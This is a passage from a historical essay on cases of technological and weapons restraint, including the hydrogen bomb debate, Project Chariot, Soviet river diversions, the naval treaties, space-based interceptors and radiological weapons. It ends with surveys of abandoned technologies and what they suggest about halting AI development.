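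The advisers could not say why Stalin would hold back. Truman had asked three officials for a recommendation, including Dean Acheson, the secretary of state. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and Conant and did not understand why they expected the Soviets to follow an American example of restraint. McGeorge Bundy, who had been Johnson's national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that neither adviser ever gave solid reasons for this hope.

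Acheson and the other two officials met Truman for seven minutes on 31 January 1950. According to one of Acheson's assistants, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They all nodded, and Truman said that in that case "we have no choice". In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman said only that the Commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons".

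Secrecy had also helped the bomb's supporters. The advisers kept their report secret and did not lobby for it, which Rabi later regretted. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's atomic energy committee, sent Truman a 5,000-word argument for the bomb and hinted at trouble in Congress if he refused. Truman made his decision before a public debate could begin, as he had wanted.

Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the options he was given, but that nobody offered him Fermi and Rabi's proposal. He slightly overstates the second point, because the Commission mentioned the proposal in one sentence of its memorandum, but no official studied it, and there is no record that anyone asked the two physicists to explain it further. They had offered an answer to Truman's question about the Russians, because the United States would have given up the bomb only as long as the Soviet Union did.

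In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York, the former Pentagon research chief, considers what would have happened if Truman had followed the majority's advice and the Soviet Union had gone ahead. He assumes that the United States would have started a crash programme after the Soviet test of August 1953, which got part of its energy from fusion, and estimates that it would then have tested a multi-megaton bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. The first such Soviet test came in November 1955, so even in this bad case the two countries would have been about level. The United States would also have had a 500-kiloton atomic bomb and a much larger stockpile than the Soviet Union.

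York's estimate makes the advice look safer than it did in 1950, but the estimate relies on test dates that nobody could have known then. York also thought the chance that American restraint would have led both countries to give up the bomb was much less than even. The two governments had begun high-priority programmes at about the same time, so the Soviet one was not a response to Truman's announcement. Coffey's *Building the hydrogen bomb* argues that the objections would have made no real difference even if they had persuaded Truman, because the Soviet Union would eventually have built the bomb and the United States would have followed. This is a fair objection to the majority's plan, but it is less convincing against a mutual pledge, which nobody proposed to Stalin.

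### Project Chariot

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission started Project Plowshare to find civilian uses for nuclear explosives. Its first large proposal, in 1958, was Project Chariot, a plan to dig a harbour at Ogotoruk Creek in north-west Alaska by detonating a row of buried bombs. The original design had a total yield of 2.5 megatons. The Inupiat villages of Point Hope and Kivalina were 32 and 41 miles away.

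Teller promoted the harbour as a port for exporting coal. George Rogers, an economist in Alaska, told him the local people lived on caribou and sea mammals. According to the journalist Joaqlin Estus, Teller replied that they could become coal miners. But the coal was hundreds of miles from the harbour, on the other side of a mountain range. Alaska's chambers of commerce liked the plan, but no mining company was waiting for a port. The Commission came to describe Chariot as an experiment in excavation, and cut the yield to 460 kilotons, then 280.

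The Commission also paid for more than 40 environmental studies, many of them through the University of Alaska. Leslie Viereck studied the plants, William Pruitt studied the mammals, and the geographer Don Foote studied how people in the area lived and hunted.

The most troubling finding was that radioactive material from fallout becomes more concentrated at each step from lichens to caribou to people. Lichens collect fallout directly because they have no roots and take what they need from the air and rain. Ground Truth Alaska's *Project Chariot* reports that the Inupiat were already taking in unusually large amounts of strontium-90, which collects in bone, because of nuclear tests elsewhere. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Bioenvironmental Features of the Ogotoruk Creek Area, Cape Thompson, Alaska* includes measurements of radioactivity in the bodies of local people. An amount of fallout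 that looked small on the ground could therefore matter a great deal to people who ate caribou.

Dan O'Neill's book *The Firecracker Boys* (1994) tells the story of the Chariot researchers. In a review of the book, David Norton, who taught a course on Chariot in Alaska, describes how Viereck, Pruitt and Foote came to believe that the Commission or the university was distorting their results. John Wolfe, who headed the Commission's environmental committee, had promised that all the scientists could publish freely. In early 1961 he published the committee's own opinions but withheld the results of the second field season. By then Viereck had decided to resign, though he badly wanted to teach at the university. Pruitt and Foote stayed on contract for some months, but the university kept none of the three.

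Forcing out the researchers did not stop their findings from spreading. Pruitt's work reached Barry Commoner, a scientist in St Louis, who shared it with other scientists and later traced his environmentalism to it. In the spring of 1961 the Alaska Conservation Society, a small local group, mailed 1,000 copies of a bulletin about the project.

The Commission held no public meeting in Point Hope until 1960, two years after proposing the explosions. Residents such as Kitty Kinneeveauk and Dan Lisbourne said frankly what they thought there. Howard Rock, who came from the village, then founded the *Tundra Times*, Alaska's first Native newspaper, with the journalist Tom Snapp. Churches carried the villagers' concerns to the rest of the country. ENR's *From the Minds of Science-Fiction Authors to the Desks of Design Firms* reports that the Interior Department, which the Commission had not consulted,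 also opposed Chariot.

In July 1962 the Commission set off Sedan, a test of nuclear excavation in Nevada. It produced five times as much fallout as the Commission had predicted, though its yield was just over a third of the yield planned for Chariot. By the end of August the Commission had quietly decided to drop the Chariot harbour.

Later accounts differ on what stopped Chariot. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Chariot, Alaska, Site Fact Sheet* mentions strong public opposition and the results of other Plowshare work. The Los Angeles Times (1992) credits the anger of the Inupiat villagers, some of whom remembered the fight as the first time they had united as a political force. Sedan probably explains the timing. It discredited the Commission's fallout forecasts just as critics were questioning them, and it gave the engineers a large crater to study, so they had less need of one in Alaska.

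The moratorium on nuclear testing also helped, because the Commission could not fire Chariot while it lasted. During that time, the researchers completed two field seasons and the villagers organised.

### What ended peaceful nuclear explosions

Plowshare continued after Chariot. In all, it set off 35 nuclear devices in 27 tests, the last in 1973, and the government stopped funding it in 1977. Other plans met similar resistance. In 1963 the Commission proposed blasting a route through California's Bristol Mountains for a highway and a railway, but the state's highway agency withdrew in 1966 and built the road by ordinary means. Local opposition stalled a plan to create underground gas storage in Pennsylvania.

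The Limited Test Ban Treaty's rule against debris crossing borders made excavation more difficult, because an explosion that digs a crater has to break through the surface. Chariot's site was a few hundred miles from Soviet territory, but the Commission dropped the project a year before the treaty and proposed the California route the year it was signed. The treaty also did not stop the Soviet Union from conducting 124 peaceful nuclear explosions. The ban probably discouraged American engineers from digging with bombs near borders and coasts, but it had little to do with the failure of projects deep underground, which needed willing neighbours and customers.

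### The Soviet rivers

In March 1971 Soviet engineers set off three 15-kiloton nuclear devices at once to dig part of a planned canal to carry water from the Pechora, a northern river, towards the Volga. The canal was a small part of a plan to turn northern and Siberian rivers south to irrigate dry farmland. According to *Pacific use of nuclear explotions* (2025), party leaders resolved in May 1975 that Siberian water should reach Central Asia by 1985. In 1984 The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* described a 1,580-mile canal from the Ob and Irtysh rivers to the Aral Sea.

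The plan had more obvious customers than Chariot. Leaders in Central Asia wanted the water and the money that would come with it. Supporters said the irrigated land could make the Soviet Union self-sufficient in grain, or even an exporter.

Scientists objected from the start, warning that taking so much fresh water from the northern rivers could disturb the Arctic climate. Some used the government's own words against the plan. In *The Idea Is Intriguing, But …* (Seventeen Moments in Soviet History), a critic writing in March 1982 pointed out that a party congress had called for planning based on scientific research. The critic could then question the research without openly opposing the party.

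In the early 1980s the dispute grew into a public campaign, which was very unusual in the Soviet Union. Its leading figure was Sergei Zalygin, a hydrologist and novelist. According to *The Soviet plan to reverse Siberia's rivers with 'peaceful nuclear explosions'* (2025), Zalygin attacked the plan's cost as well as its effects on nature, and complained that its supporters used its size to belittle their opponents. He and six other prominent people, including the novelist Valentin Rasputin, signed a letter against the plan in the newspaper *Sovetskaya Rossiya*. Most of the campaigners were outsiders, so the campaign was as much public opposition as insider dissent.

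In March 1986 Leonard Vid, a senior official at the state planning agency, told reporters that "at present, we can manage without" water from the northern rivers. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Drop Plan to Divert Northern River Flow* described this as both a victory for the writers and a reflection of the wishes of Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become leader a year earlier. The party's Central Committee and the government formally halted the work in August.

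Critics had objected for more than a decade while the project continued under earlier leaders. It was abandoned within about a year of Gorbachev taking power, so the change of leader was probably the immediate cause. He was trying to reform a struggling economy, which gave him a strong reason to avoid the expense. Central Asia Climate Portal's *The project to divert Siberian rivers to Central Asia is being revived* puts the estimated cost at 32.8 billion roubles. The Chernobyl nuclear disaster in April may have strengthened the environmental case before August, but it came after Vid's announcement.

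The writers still mattered, because they made cancellation popular in Russia. Marcy's *Perestroika*, a Marxist critique of Gorbachev's reforms, presents the decision as a victory for the richer north over the poorer south. That reading is partisan, but the people who most wanted the water did lose. Central Asia is still short of water and, according to the portal's title, supporters have since revived the plan. Russian scientists are again calling it impractical.

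### When dissent works

The two successful campaigns suggest four conditions that help dissent to succeed. The hydrogen bomb's opponents had none of them.

| Condition | Hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Project Chariot | Soviet rivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence the sponsor cannot dismiss | No: moral arguments and forecasts | Yes: its own studies and the Sedan test | Partly: uncertain forecasts, but a very large bill |
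| An outside body able to refuse money or permission | No: Congress's atomic energy committee wanted the bomb | Partly: the Interior Department objected | Yes: the planning agency and party leaders |
| A weak customer | No: the Joint Chiefs wanted it | Yes: no company needed the harbour | Partly: Central Asian leaders wanted it but had less power than Moscow |
| No rival thought to be close behind | No | Yes | Yes |

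The hydrogen bomb's opponents had none of these advantages, so we cannot tell from their defeat which one mattered most. Truman's question suggests that it was the rival, because people believed the Soviet Union was close behind, whether or not York was right that the United States could safely have waited.

Having an outside body to appeal to also seems to matter a great deal. Nixon overrode Garwin's report on the supersonic airliner, but Garwin had more effect after he testified to Congress, which could refuse to fund the plane. Sakharov objected to new nuclear tests in 1961 but could appeal to nobody above Khrushchev.

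Not every condition is necessary. The 60-megaton bomb that Murray opposed had a powerful customer and a Soviet rival, yet Eisenhower never approved it, partly because of the likely publicity. This suggests that secrecy belongs on the list too. Chariot's critics made their findings public before the university forced them out, while the hydrogen bomb's critics kept their advice secret. Oppenheimer, one of those who kept quiet, still lost his security clearance in 1954, after hearings in which his opposition to the bomb was one of the charges.

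Dissent may succeed only against projects that are already in trouble and would have been cancelled anyway. This is quite plausible for the Soviet river diversions, since a new leader short of money might have dropped them even if novelists had not objected. But projects in trouble can last a long time. The nuclear-powered bomber project continued for 13 years after the Lexington panel warned that missiles might make it obsolete. Chariot had no believable economic purpose almost from the beginning, and the Commission responded by making the explosion smaller and calling it an experiment. The Commission wanted the crater more than the harbour, so a lack of coal would not have stopped it. Without the biologists' and villagers' opposition, it could well have fired some version of Chariot soon after the moratorium ended.

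## Do agreements restrain weapons better than loss of interest?

The testing moratorium, which gave Project Chariot's critics time to organise, lasted less than three years. But the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleship size for fourteen years, and the ABM Treaty of 1972 kept the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles for thirty years. The same two countries gave up radiological weapons in the 1950s without an agreement, and neither seems to have gone back to them.

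### Battleships

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning battleships of more than 40,000 tons, when most existing ones weighed less than 33,000. Britain had designed one with 18-inch guns, while the largest on any battleship afloat were 16-inch. In February 1922 the three countries, along with France and Italy, agreed to stop. The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limited new "capital ships" (battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers) to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. It also limited each navy's total tonnage.

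| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The treaty required the United States, Britain and Japan to get rid of nearly every capital ship it did not list by name, including those still under construction. They had six months to strip the surplus ships of their fighting equipment and eighteen months to sink them, break them up or turn them into targets. The United States had to scrap 28 ships, according to the encyclopedia entry *Five-Power Naval Treaty*. Admiralty Trilogy's slide deck *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025) puts the total for all the navies at more than 1.6 million tons, about three times the American allowance.

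Navies shifted their competition to smaller ships (cruisers, destroyers and submarines) until a second treaty was signed in London in 1930. The first treaty had limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but had not limited the number of cruisers. The London treaty also prolonged the halt in battleship building. NavWeaps' text of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* commits the parties not to start replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936, with a few exceptions.

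Some navies cheated, mostly by understating the weight of their ships. Italy's Zara-class cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by more than a tenth, and the battleships it began in 1934 weighed about 40,000 tons instead of the permitted 35,000. These violations gave Italy somewhat better ships but did not restart the arms race.

The race restarted because Japan left the treaty openly, giving the required two years' notice in December 1934. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Britain, which still wanted limits, began two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it could. That November Japan began the Yamato, which weighed more than 60,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns. The United States later planned five Montana-class battleships of about 60,000 tons.

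The US Navy cancelled its Montana-class battleships in 1943, before starting any of them, because it needed the steel and shipyards for aircraft carriers and other vessels. Carrier aircraft could attack targets 200 miles away, while a battleship's guns reached about 25 miles. Battleships were still hard to sink, but they had too little to do. Carrier aircraft working alone sank only two at sea, the Yamato and its sister ship Musashi, and each attack took hundreds of planes. No navy has started a traditional battleship since the Second World War. The United States used its last ones mainly to bombard the shore and retired them in 1992. In December 2025 President Trump announced a new class of "battleships" of 30,000 to 40,000 tons, but their main weapons would be missiles.

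The treaty had also helped carriers develop. It let each navy save money by finishing two surplus hulls as carriers of up to 33,000 tons, above the usual limit of 27,000. The United States built the Lexington and Saratoga this way, and Japan built the Akagi and Kaga.

Battleships stopped growing in 1922 because of a treaty, and disappeared two decades later because navies no longer had much use for them. Cost contributed to the treaty, since Britain was in debt from the First World War and Congress was reluctant to pay for the American ships. Some of those ships would probably never have been finished even without the treaty. But it seems to have delayed battleships with 18-inch guns by well over a decade, even though admirals wanted them.

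### Missile interceptors in orbit

A long-range missile is easiest to destroy in its first few minutes of flight, while its engines are burning, because it is bright, fragile and still carrying its warheads and decoys. An interceptor in orbit could reach it over the middle of a large country, where ships and ground bases are too far away to stop it.

Interceptors in low orbit, like bombardment satellites, cannot stay above one place. Suppose an interceptor can reach any missile within 600 kilometres before the missile's engines burn out. It covers about 1.1 million square kilometres, or 1/450 of the Earth's surface. If the interceptors are spread evenly, the defender needs about 450 in orbit to keep an average of one in range of a given launch site. To stop ten missiles fired together from the same area, using one interceptor per missile, the defender needs about 4,500. Well-chosen orbits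 reduce these numbers, but an attacker who adds a few missiles can still force the defender to add many more satellites.

The United States studied a space-based missile defence called BAMBI in the 1960s and dropped it before the ABM Treaty. The treaty banned even the testing of space-based defences. It originally allowed each country two ground-based sites with 100 interceptors each, but a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The United States finished its site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and closed it within months because such a small defence was of little use against the Soviet arsenal. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow.

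Interest in space-based interceptors returned after President Reagan's 1983 speech calling for a defence against nuclear missiles. Brilliant Pebbles, a design from Livermore, would have put small interceptors in orbit, each able to find and ram a missile by itself. The 1990 plan included about 4,600 of them. In 1991, as the Soviet threat receded, the Bush administration cut the number to about 1,000, enough to defend against a limited attack.

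*Space Weapons or Space Arms Control?* (Garwin 2001) restates an objection that Garwin, the physicist who also testified against the supersonic airliner, first published in 1990. He argued that the Soviet Union could shoot the interceptors down from the ground for much less than it cost to put them up. Satellites are more fragile than warheads and follow predictable paths, and an attacker can choose when to strike. The Soviet Union could also attack while the first few were going up, before there were enough to protect one another. Garwin had long opposed weapons in space, but supporters of the system still needed an answer to his argument and had no inexpensive one.

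The Clinton administration ended Brilliant Pebbles in 1993. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, the test flights had gone badly, and the Pentagon was more worried about short-range missiles like those Iraq had fired in the 1991 Gulf War. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was also an obstacle, because Congress wanted the first missile defence system to comply with it. These causes are hard to separate using the events of 1993 alone.

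President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the treaty lapsed six months later. By 2004 the United States was installing ground-based interceptors in Alaska as part of a national defence that the treaty had forbidden, so the treaty had been holding back the ground-based system. But the United States put no interceptors in orbit, although the treaty no longer prohibited them. Cost and doubts about their usefulness were enough to prevent that for another two decades.

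Golden Dome revived the idea in January 2025, when Trump ordered a defence of the United States against missiles from any country, including Russia and China. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has since described a more modest first stage. By 2028, it would combine existing systems to defend against a surprise attack on the country's leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation". More advanced technology would follow by 2035.

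The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that fully carrying out Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein's figure is $185 billion over ten years. The two estimates cover different periods and probably different systems, and the Pentagon has refused to give the budget office the briefings it would need to compare them. *Golden Dome Tracker*, from the trade publication Host (2026), gives a figure of up to $3.6 trillion over 20 years, which is best treated as an upper bound.

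The orbital interceptors are still prototypes. *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* (Jamison, 2026) lists Anduril, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon among the companies developing them. Twelve contractors had passed a first round of ground tests by August 2026. In the next round, starting in 2027, they must fly an interceptor to a chosen point in space. Each team that succeeds will receive $126 million, and the first will receive another $40 million, out of a planned $3.2 billion in prizes. The government has also ordered 36 missile-tracking satellites for up to $1.75 billion (Dinner, 2026, *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*).

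Rockets have become much cheaper since 1993, which removes part of the old objection. But analysts cited in *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (Albon, 2025) expect most of the cost to come from the interceptors. A full system could still need thousands of them (Scoles, 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*).

A lack of money may stop the programme again. Congress provided $5.6 billion for space-based interceptors in July 2025. By August 2026 Guetlein's office had committed 90 percent of Golden Dome's funding, according to Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026). The administration wanted another $18 billion through a special budget bill, but in September the Senate majority leader, John Thune, indicated that the bill was unlikely to pass. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget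 Uncertainty Amid Growth* (2026) reports that Guetlein had warned the effort would probably end without the extra money.

The ABM Treaty banned space-based interceptors. When the United States left the treaty in 2002, losing that ban seemed to matter little because nobody was about to build them. The ban would matter much more now, because it would forbid the flight tests planned for 2027.

### Radiological weapons

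A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, to kill people or make an area too dangerous to enter. American government scientists proposed one in May 1941, listing it ahead of the atomic bomb among the possible military uses of splitting the atom. The United States tested such weapons after the war but gave them up by about 1954. The Soviet Union began work on them in 1947, tested prototypes, and stopped in about 1958.

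Scientists promoted the American radiological weapon but never won over the armed services, Congress or the White House, as Potter, Bidgood and colleagues show in *Death Dust*. The weapon had no compelling mission and competed for money with chemical and nuclear weapons. AP's *Documents show U.S. pondered pursuing radiological warfare* also attributes its end partly to the Defense Department's belief that nuclear weapons were "a better bet".

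The weapon's historians told Kaplan, in an interview also called *Death Dust*, that the choice of material and the lack of dedicated production helped to end the American programme. A weapon of this kind needs a substance that gives off strong gamma radiation and has a half-life of between several weeks and about a year. A substance that decays more slowly gives off less radiation for its weight, and one that decays faster will not last in storage. The Americans chose tantalum-182, whose half-life is about 115 days, so almost 90 percent of a stockpile would decay within a year. Reactors would have had to keep replacing it, and the government wanted them to make plutonium for bombs.

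The two countries did not stop through a tacit bargain. American intelligence did not know about the Soviet programme, so the American decision to stop could not have depended on it. The Soviet Union did know about the American work, which was one of its main reasons for starting. Potter and colleagues count the end of the American programme among the reasons the Soviet one faded, along with the loss of its senior backers and competition from other weapons. Bidgood said much the same in International Security's *The Little-Known History of Radiological Weapons* (2021). However, the two programmes ended about four years apart, which makes a strong link less likely. Even a strong link would mean only that the Soviet Union was losing a reason to compete.

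Britain lost interest in radiological weapons around the time of its first nuclear test, in 1952. But some countries without nuclear weapons pursued them even after the superpowers had lost interest. Egypt seems to have tried to develop them in the early 1960s, though much of the evidence comes from Israel. Iraq tested three prototypes in the mid-1980s before it gave up too. No country appears to have deployed a radiological weapon.

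In July 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed a treaty to ban radiological weapons, which both had abandoned more than twenty years earlier. The proposal failed even though neither sponsor wanted the weapons. *It's time to prohibit radiological weapons*, by Bidgood, Meyer and Potter, attributes the failure to disagreements about definitions and to the low priority many governments gave the matter because the earlier programmes were secret. Some governments also wanted the ban to cover attacks on nuclear facilities, and that dispute became more heated after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in June 1981.

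### How long the restraints lasted

| Weapon | Main restraint | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships over 35,000 tons | Formal agreement | 1922–1936 | Japan left |
| Traditional battleships of any size | Lack of use | Since the 1940s | Nothing so far |
| American nationwide missile defence | Formal agreement, and doubts that it would work | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
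| American interceptors in orbit | Cost and lack of use, with a formal agreement until 2002 | 1993–2025 | Golden Dome |
| American and Soviet radiological weapons | Lack of use | Since 1954 and 1958 | Nothing so far |

Loss of interest has restrained weapons for longer than agreements have in these cases, but the comparison is unfair to agreements because they have to restrain people who still want the weapon. Historians also tend to notice a loss of interest only when it lasts. If a government loses interest in a weapon for two years and then builds it, the episode looks like a delay.

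An agreement can require a country to give notice before it leaves, which gives its rivals time to prepare. Japan had to give two years' notice to leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the United States had to give six months' notice to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A government that has merely lost interest in a weapon can change its mind in secret. A weapon's usefulness also depends on each country's circumstances, as Iraq's programme showed, but a treaty can bind even countries that would find the weapon useful.

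### Why arms control is rare

If two rivals build weapons against each other and end up no safer, both would be better off agreeing not to build them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals rarely agree because inspectors sent to check compliance may also learn things that would help the other side in a war. An agreement must therefore reveal enough to expose cheating without making the inspected country vulnerable. The usual explanation is that each rival fears the other will cheat, but the paper considers this incomplete because a country could prove its compliance by letting inspectors in.

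Their model shows how much monitoring is enough. One country is tempted to build a weapon in secret, and the other rewards it for not doing so. Without inspections, the agreement holds if

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ \ge\ \delta\lambda G - k$$

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the rival detects work that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the largest reward the rival can offer, *G* is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than after being caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of the work. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts future gains and losses. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

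Suppose a year of secret work costs $1 billion and has a one in ten chance of producing a weapon worth $40 billion to the cheater, and the reward for complying is worth $5 billion. Ignoring δ, the expected gain from cheating is $3 billion. The agreement holds only if the rival would detect a year's work that has not produced the weapon at least 56 percent of the time. It needs inspections only if spies and satellites cannot detect the work that often, and it then fails if the necessary inspections would reveal too much.

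Coe and Vaynman explain why the treaties between the world wars covered battleships but not armies or aircraft. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military planes, and only inspectors could have tracked the change. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have shown how weak it was. In 1932 the Admiralty admitted privately that some of its stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level".

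In the early 1980s the United States proposed banning intermediate-range missiles, with inspections of any related site at any time, but then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. Negotiators later agreed on inspections at fewer sites, with a sensor at one factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing details of other missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

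The Yamato fits the theory poorly. The Admiralty had expected to detect any large excess in a ship's weight, but Japan hid the ship behind screens, and Western navies did not learn its true size until well into the war. Japan had already left the treaty, so this was not cheating, but it suggests that spies were worse at measuring ships than at counting them. The theory also explains why agreements begin better than it explains why they end. Neither Japan in 1934 nor the United States in 2001 left because it had caught anyone cheating, and Bidgood and colleagues do not list monitoring among the main reasons the radiological treaty failed.

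### Do states sign away only what they no longer want?

Sceptics argue that agreements get credit for restraint that would have happened anyway, because governments give up only weapons they have stopped wanting. The Outer Space Treaty's ban on orbital bombs fits this argument well. SALT I, the 1972 agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers, partly fits it. Coe and Vaynman point out that a similar proposal had failed in 1964 and attribute the later success to better spy satellites. But the United States had stopped adding launchers in 1967, so in 1972 it was agreeing to a limit it had already set itself.

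Signatories have often gone straight back to a weapon when an agreement ended. If the sceptics were right in general, little would have changed. Britain began new battleships on the first day it could, and the United States was installing missile interceptors in Alaska about two years after leaving the ABM Treaty. The INF Treaty led the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy nearly 2,700 missiles. The United States accused Russia of secretly building a banned missile and left the treaty in August 2019, then tested a missile with a banned range later that month. Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine in 2024.

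Governments seem to have stayed interested in battleships and missile defence while the treaties restrained them. A battleship takes years to design, so Britain must have wanted new ones while the naval treaty was still in force. Congress made it national policy in 1999 to deploy a missile defence as soon as the technology allowed, three years before the ABM Treaty ended. In the case of the INF Treaty, governments may have lost interest and then regained it, since more than thirty years passed between the signing and the American withdrawal.

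Governments can have good reasons to give up weapons they want. In 1922 the United States could have outbuilt Japan, so accepting a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one was arguably better for Japan than an open race. Supporters of an agreement can also have different motives. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the ABM Treaty lasted because it served people who wanted disarmament, a stable balance or an advantage over the Soviet Union.

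A government that gives up a weapon it wants usually does so in exchange for its rival's restraint, and it may later decide that it is giving up too much. By 1934 Japan's navy no longer accepted a smaller fleet as a fair exchange for limits on the American one. By 2001 Russia was too poor to build a large missile defence, so its promise not to build one mattered little to the United States, which wanted a defence against North Korea.

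## What can surveys of abandoned technologies prove?

Battleships and missile interceptors are only a few cases, and someone else could choose others that support the opposite conclusion. To avoid this problem, several researchers have collected many examples of abandoned technologies, mostly to learn whether the world could stop the development of dangerous AI.

### Maas's list

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has the longest list of candidate cases. In online comments, he said it had about 160 and that many needed much more research. He scored each case on how strong the restraint was and how well it carries over to advanced AI, and described the scoring as subjective.

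His Verfassungsblog essay sorts a sample of the cases into two groups. The first consists of technologies that arrived late. Weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, though nobody had decided against it, and English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Other delays came from local tastes, government policy, bureaucratic infighting or earlier investment in a different approach. The second group consists of technologies that somebody considered and deliberately gave up. Treaties ended American weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, and a Soviet committee stopped an early version of the internet. Only this second group is restraint in the usual sense.

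Some of the causes Maas gives are doubtful. He says electric cars lost to petrol cars in the United States because petrol cars came to seem more masculine and appealed to people who wanted to go touring. But touring required range, which the batteries of the time could not provide, so electric cars may have lost because they were less useful, rather than because of taste.

Maas thinks his list is too short because people remember frightening new weapons and failed treaties, while unbuilt technologies end up in footnotes or leave no public record. He concludes that states have shown more restraint than one would expect from their rational interests.

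Maas is more cautious about AI. Projects were easier to stop when they took a long time to develop and produced nothing profitable along the way, when one institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. He thinks these conditions are absent or weaker for AI, which also lacks many of the features that made weapons bans possible. Some people who want a halt concede part of this. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues for building the means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide, but admits that there are "no perfect historical analogies" and that AI may need more monitoring than other technologies because its infrastructure has so many other uses.

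### Three valuable technologies

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, set a stricter standard. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on others. AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied three such cases: geoengineering, which would cool the planet, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere; nuclear power; and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to get results sooner. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the losses from each refusal.

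| Technology | Value forgone | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
| Vaccine challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during Covid-19 | Ethics boards get blamed for harm but little credit for benefits |

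These figures are very rough. AI Impacts' own summary, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, puts the loss from doing without challenge trials at "many thousands of lives" and billions or trillions of dollars, which could be far less. The geoengineering figure is a forecast. The summary calls it unsurprising that nobody has deployed the technology yet, because warming is not yet very expensive, so most of the temptation to deploy it is still to come.

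The summary's main finding is that social norms can stop a valuable technology, especially when regulators enforce them. A drug company that infected volunteers against the rules might not survive the scandal. Scientists have the most influence early on. Climate researchers treated geoengineering as taboo until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo, and the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years. Blocking the use of a technology can also slow its development. From about 1970, regulation and protest reduced the number of new nuclear plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply.

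The cases are weaker evidence of restraint if the developers stood to gain little from going ahead. Replacing coal with nuclear power makes the air cleaner, but a power company cannot charge people for cleaner air. A faster vaccine trial would have saved lives without necessarily earning Pfizer or Moderna much more. The summary says the temptation might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion, and that this is the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. It also says that the value of AI will probably be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and that a taboo probably would not work as well in a field where so many people have already built careers.

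### How much did protest matter?

Mustafa Suleyman, now Microsoft's AI chief, asks in *The Coming Wave* whether we have ever "said no" to a spreading technology, and answers that general-purpose technologies nearly always spread. Harrison (2023) replies in *Efficacy of AI Activism* that electricity and the printing press are the wrong comparison, because a few tinkerers developed them without the backing of large companies or rival governments. Harrison looked instead at technologies with powerful backers and organised opponents, and estimated how many percentage points protest added to the chance of each outcome.

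| Outcome | Added by protest |
|---|---|
| Britain adopts specific emissions cuts, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Harvard's geoengineering experiment, SCoPEx, is cancelled | 30–60 |
| Europe stops approving new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Reagan moves towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| A British geoengineering experiment, SPICE, is cancelled | 10–30 |
| Germany phases out nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
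| Countries ban CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Nuclear treaties follow Reagan's change of position | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan gives up its nuclear weapons, 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden gives up its nuclear weapons programme, 1960s | 1–15 |
| International rules on CFCs become stricter, from 1990 | 1–10 |

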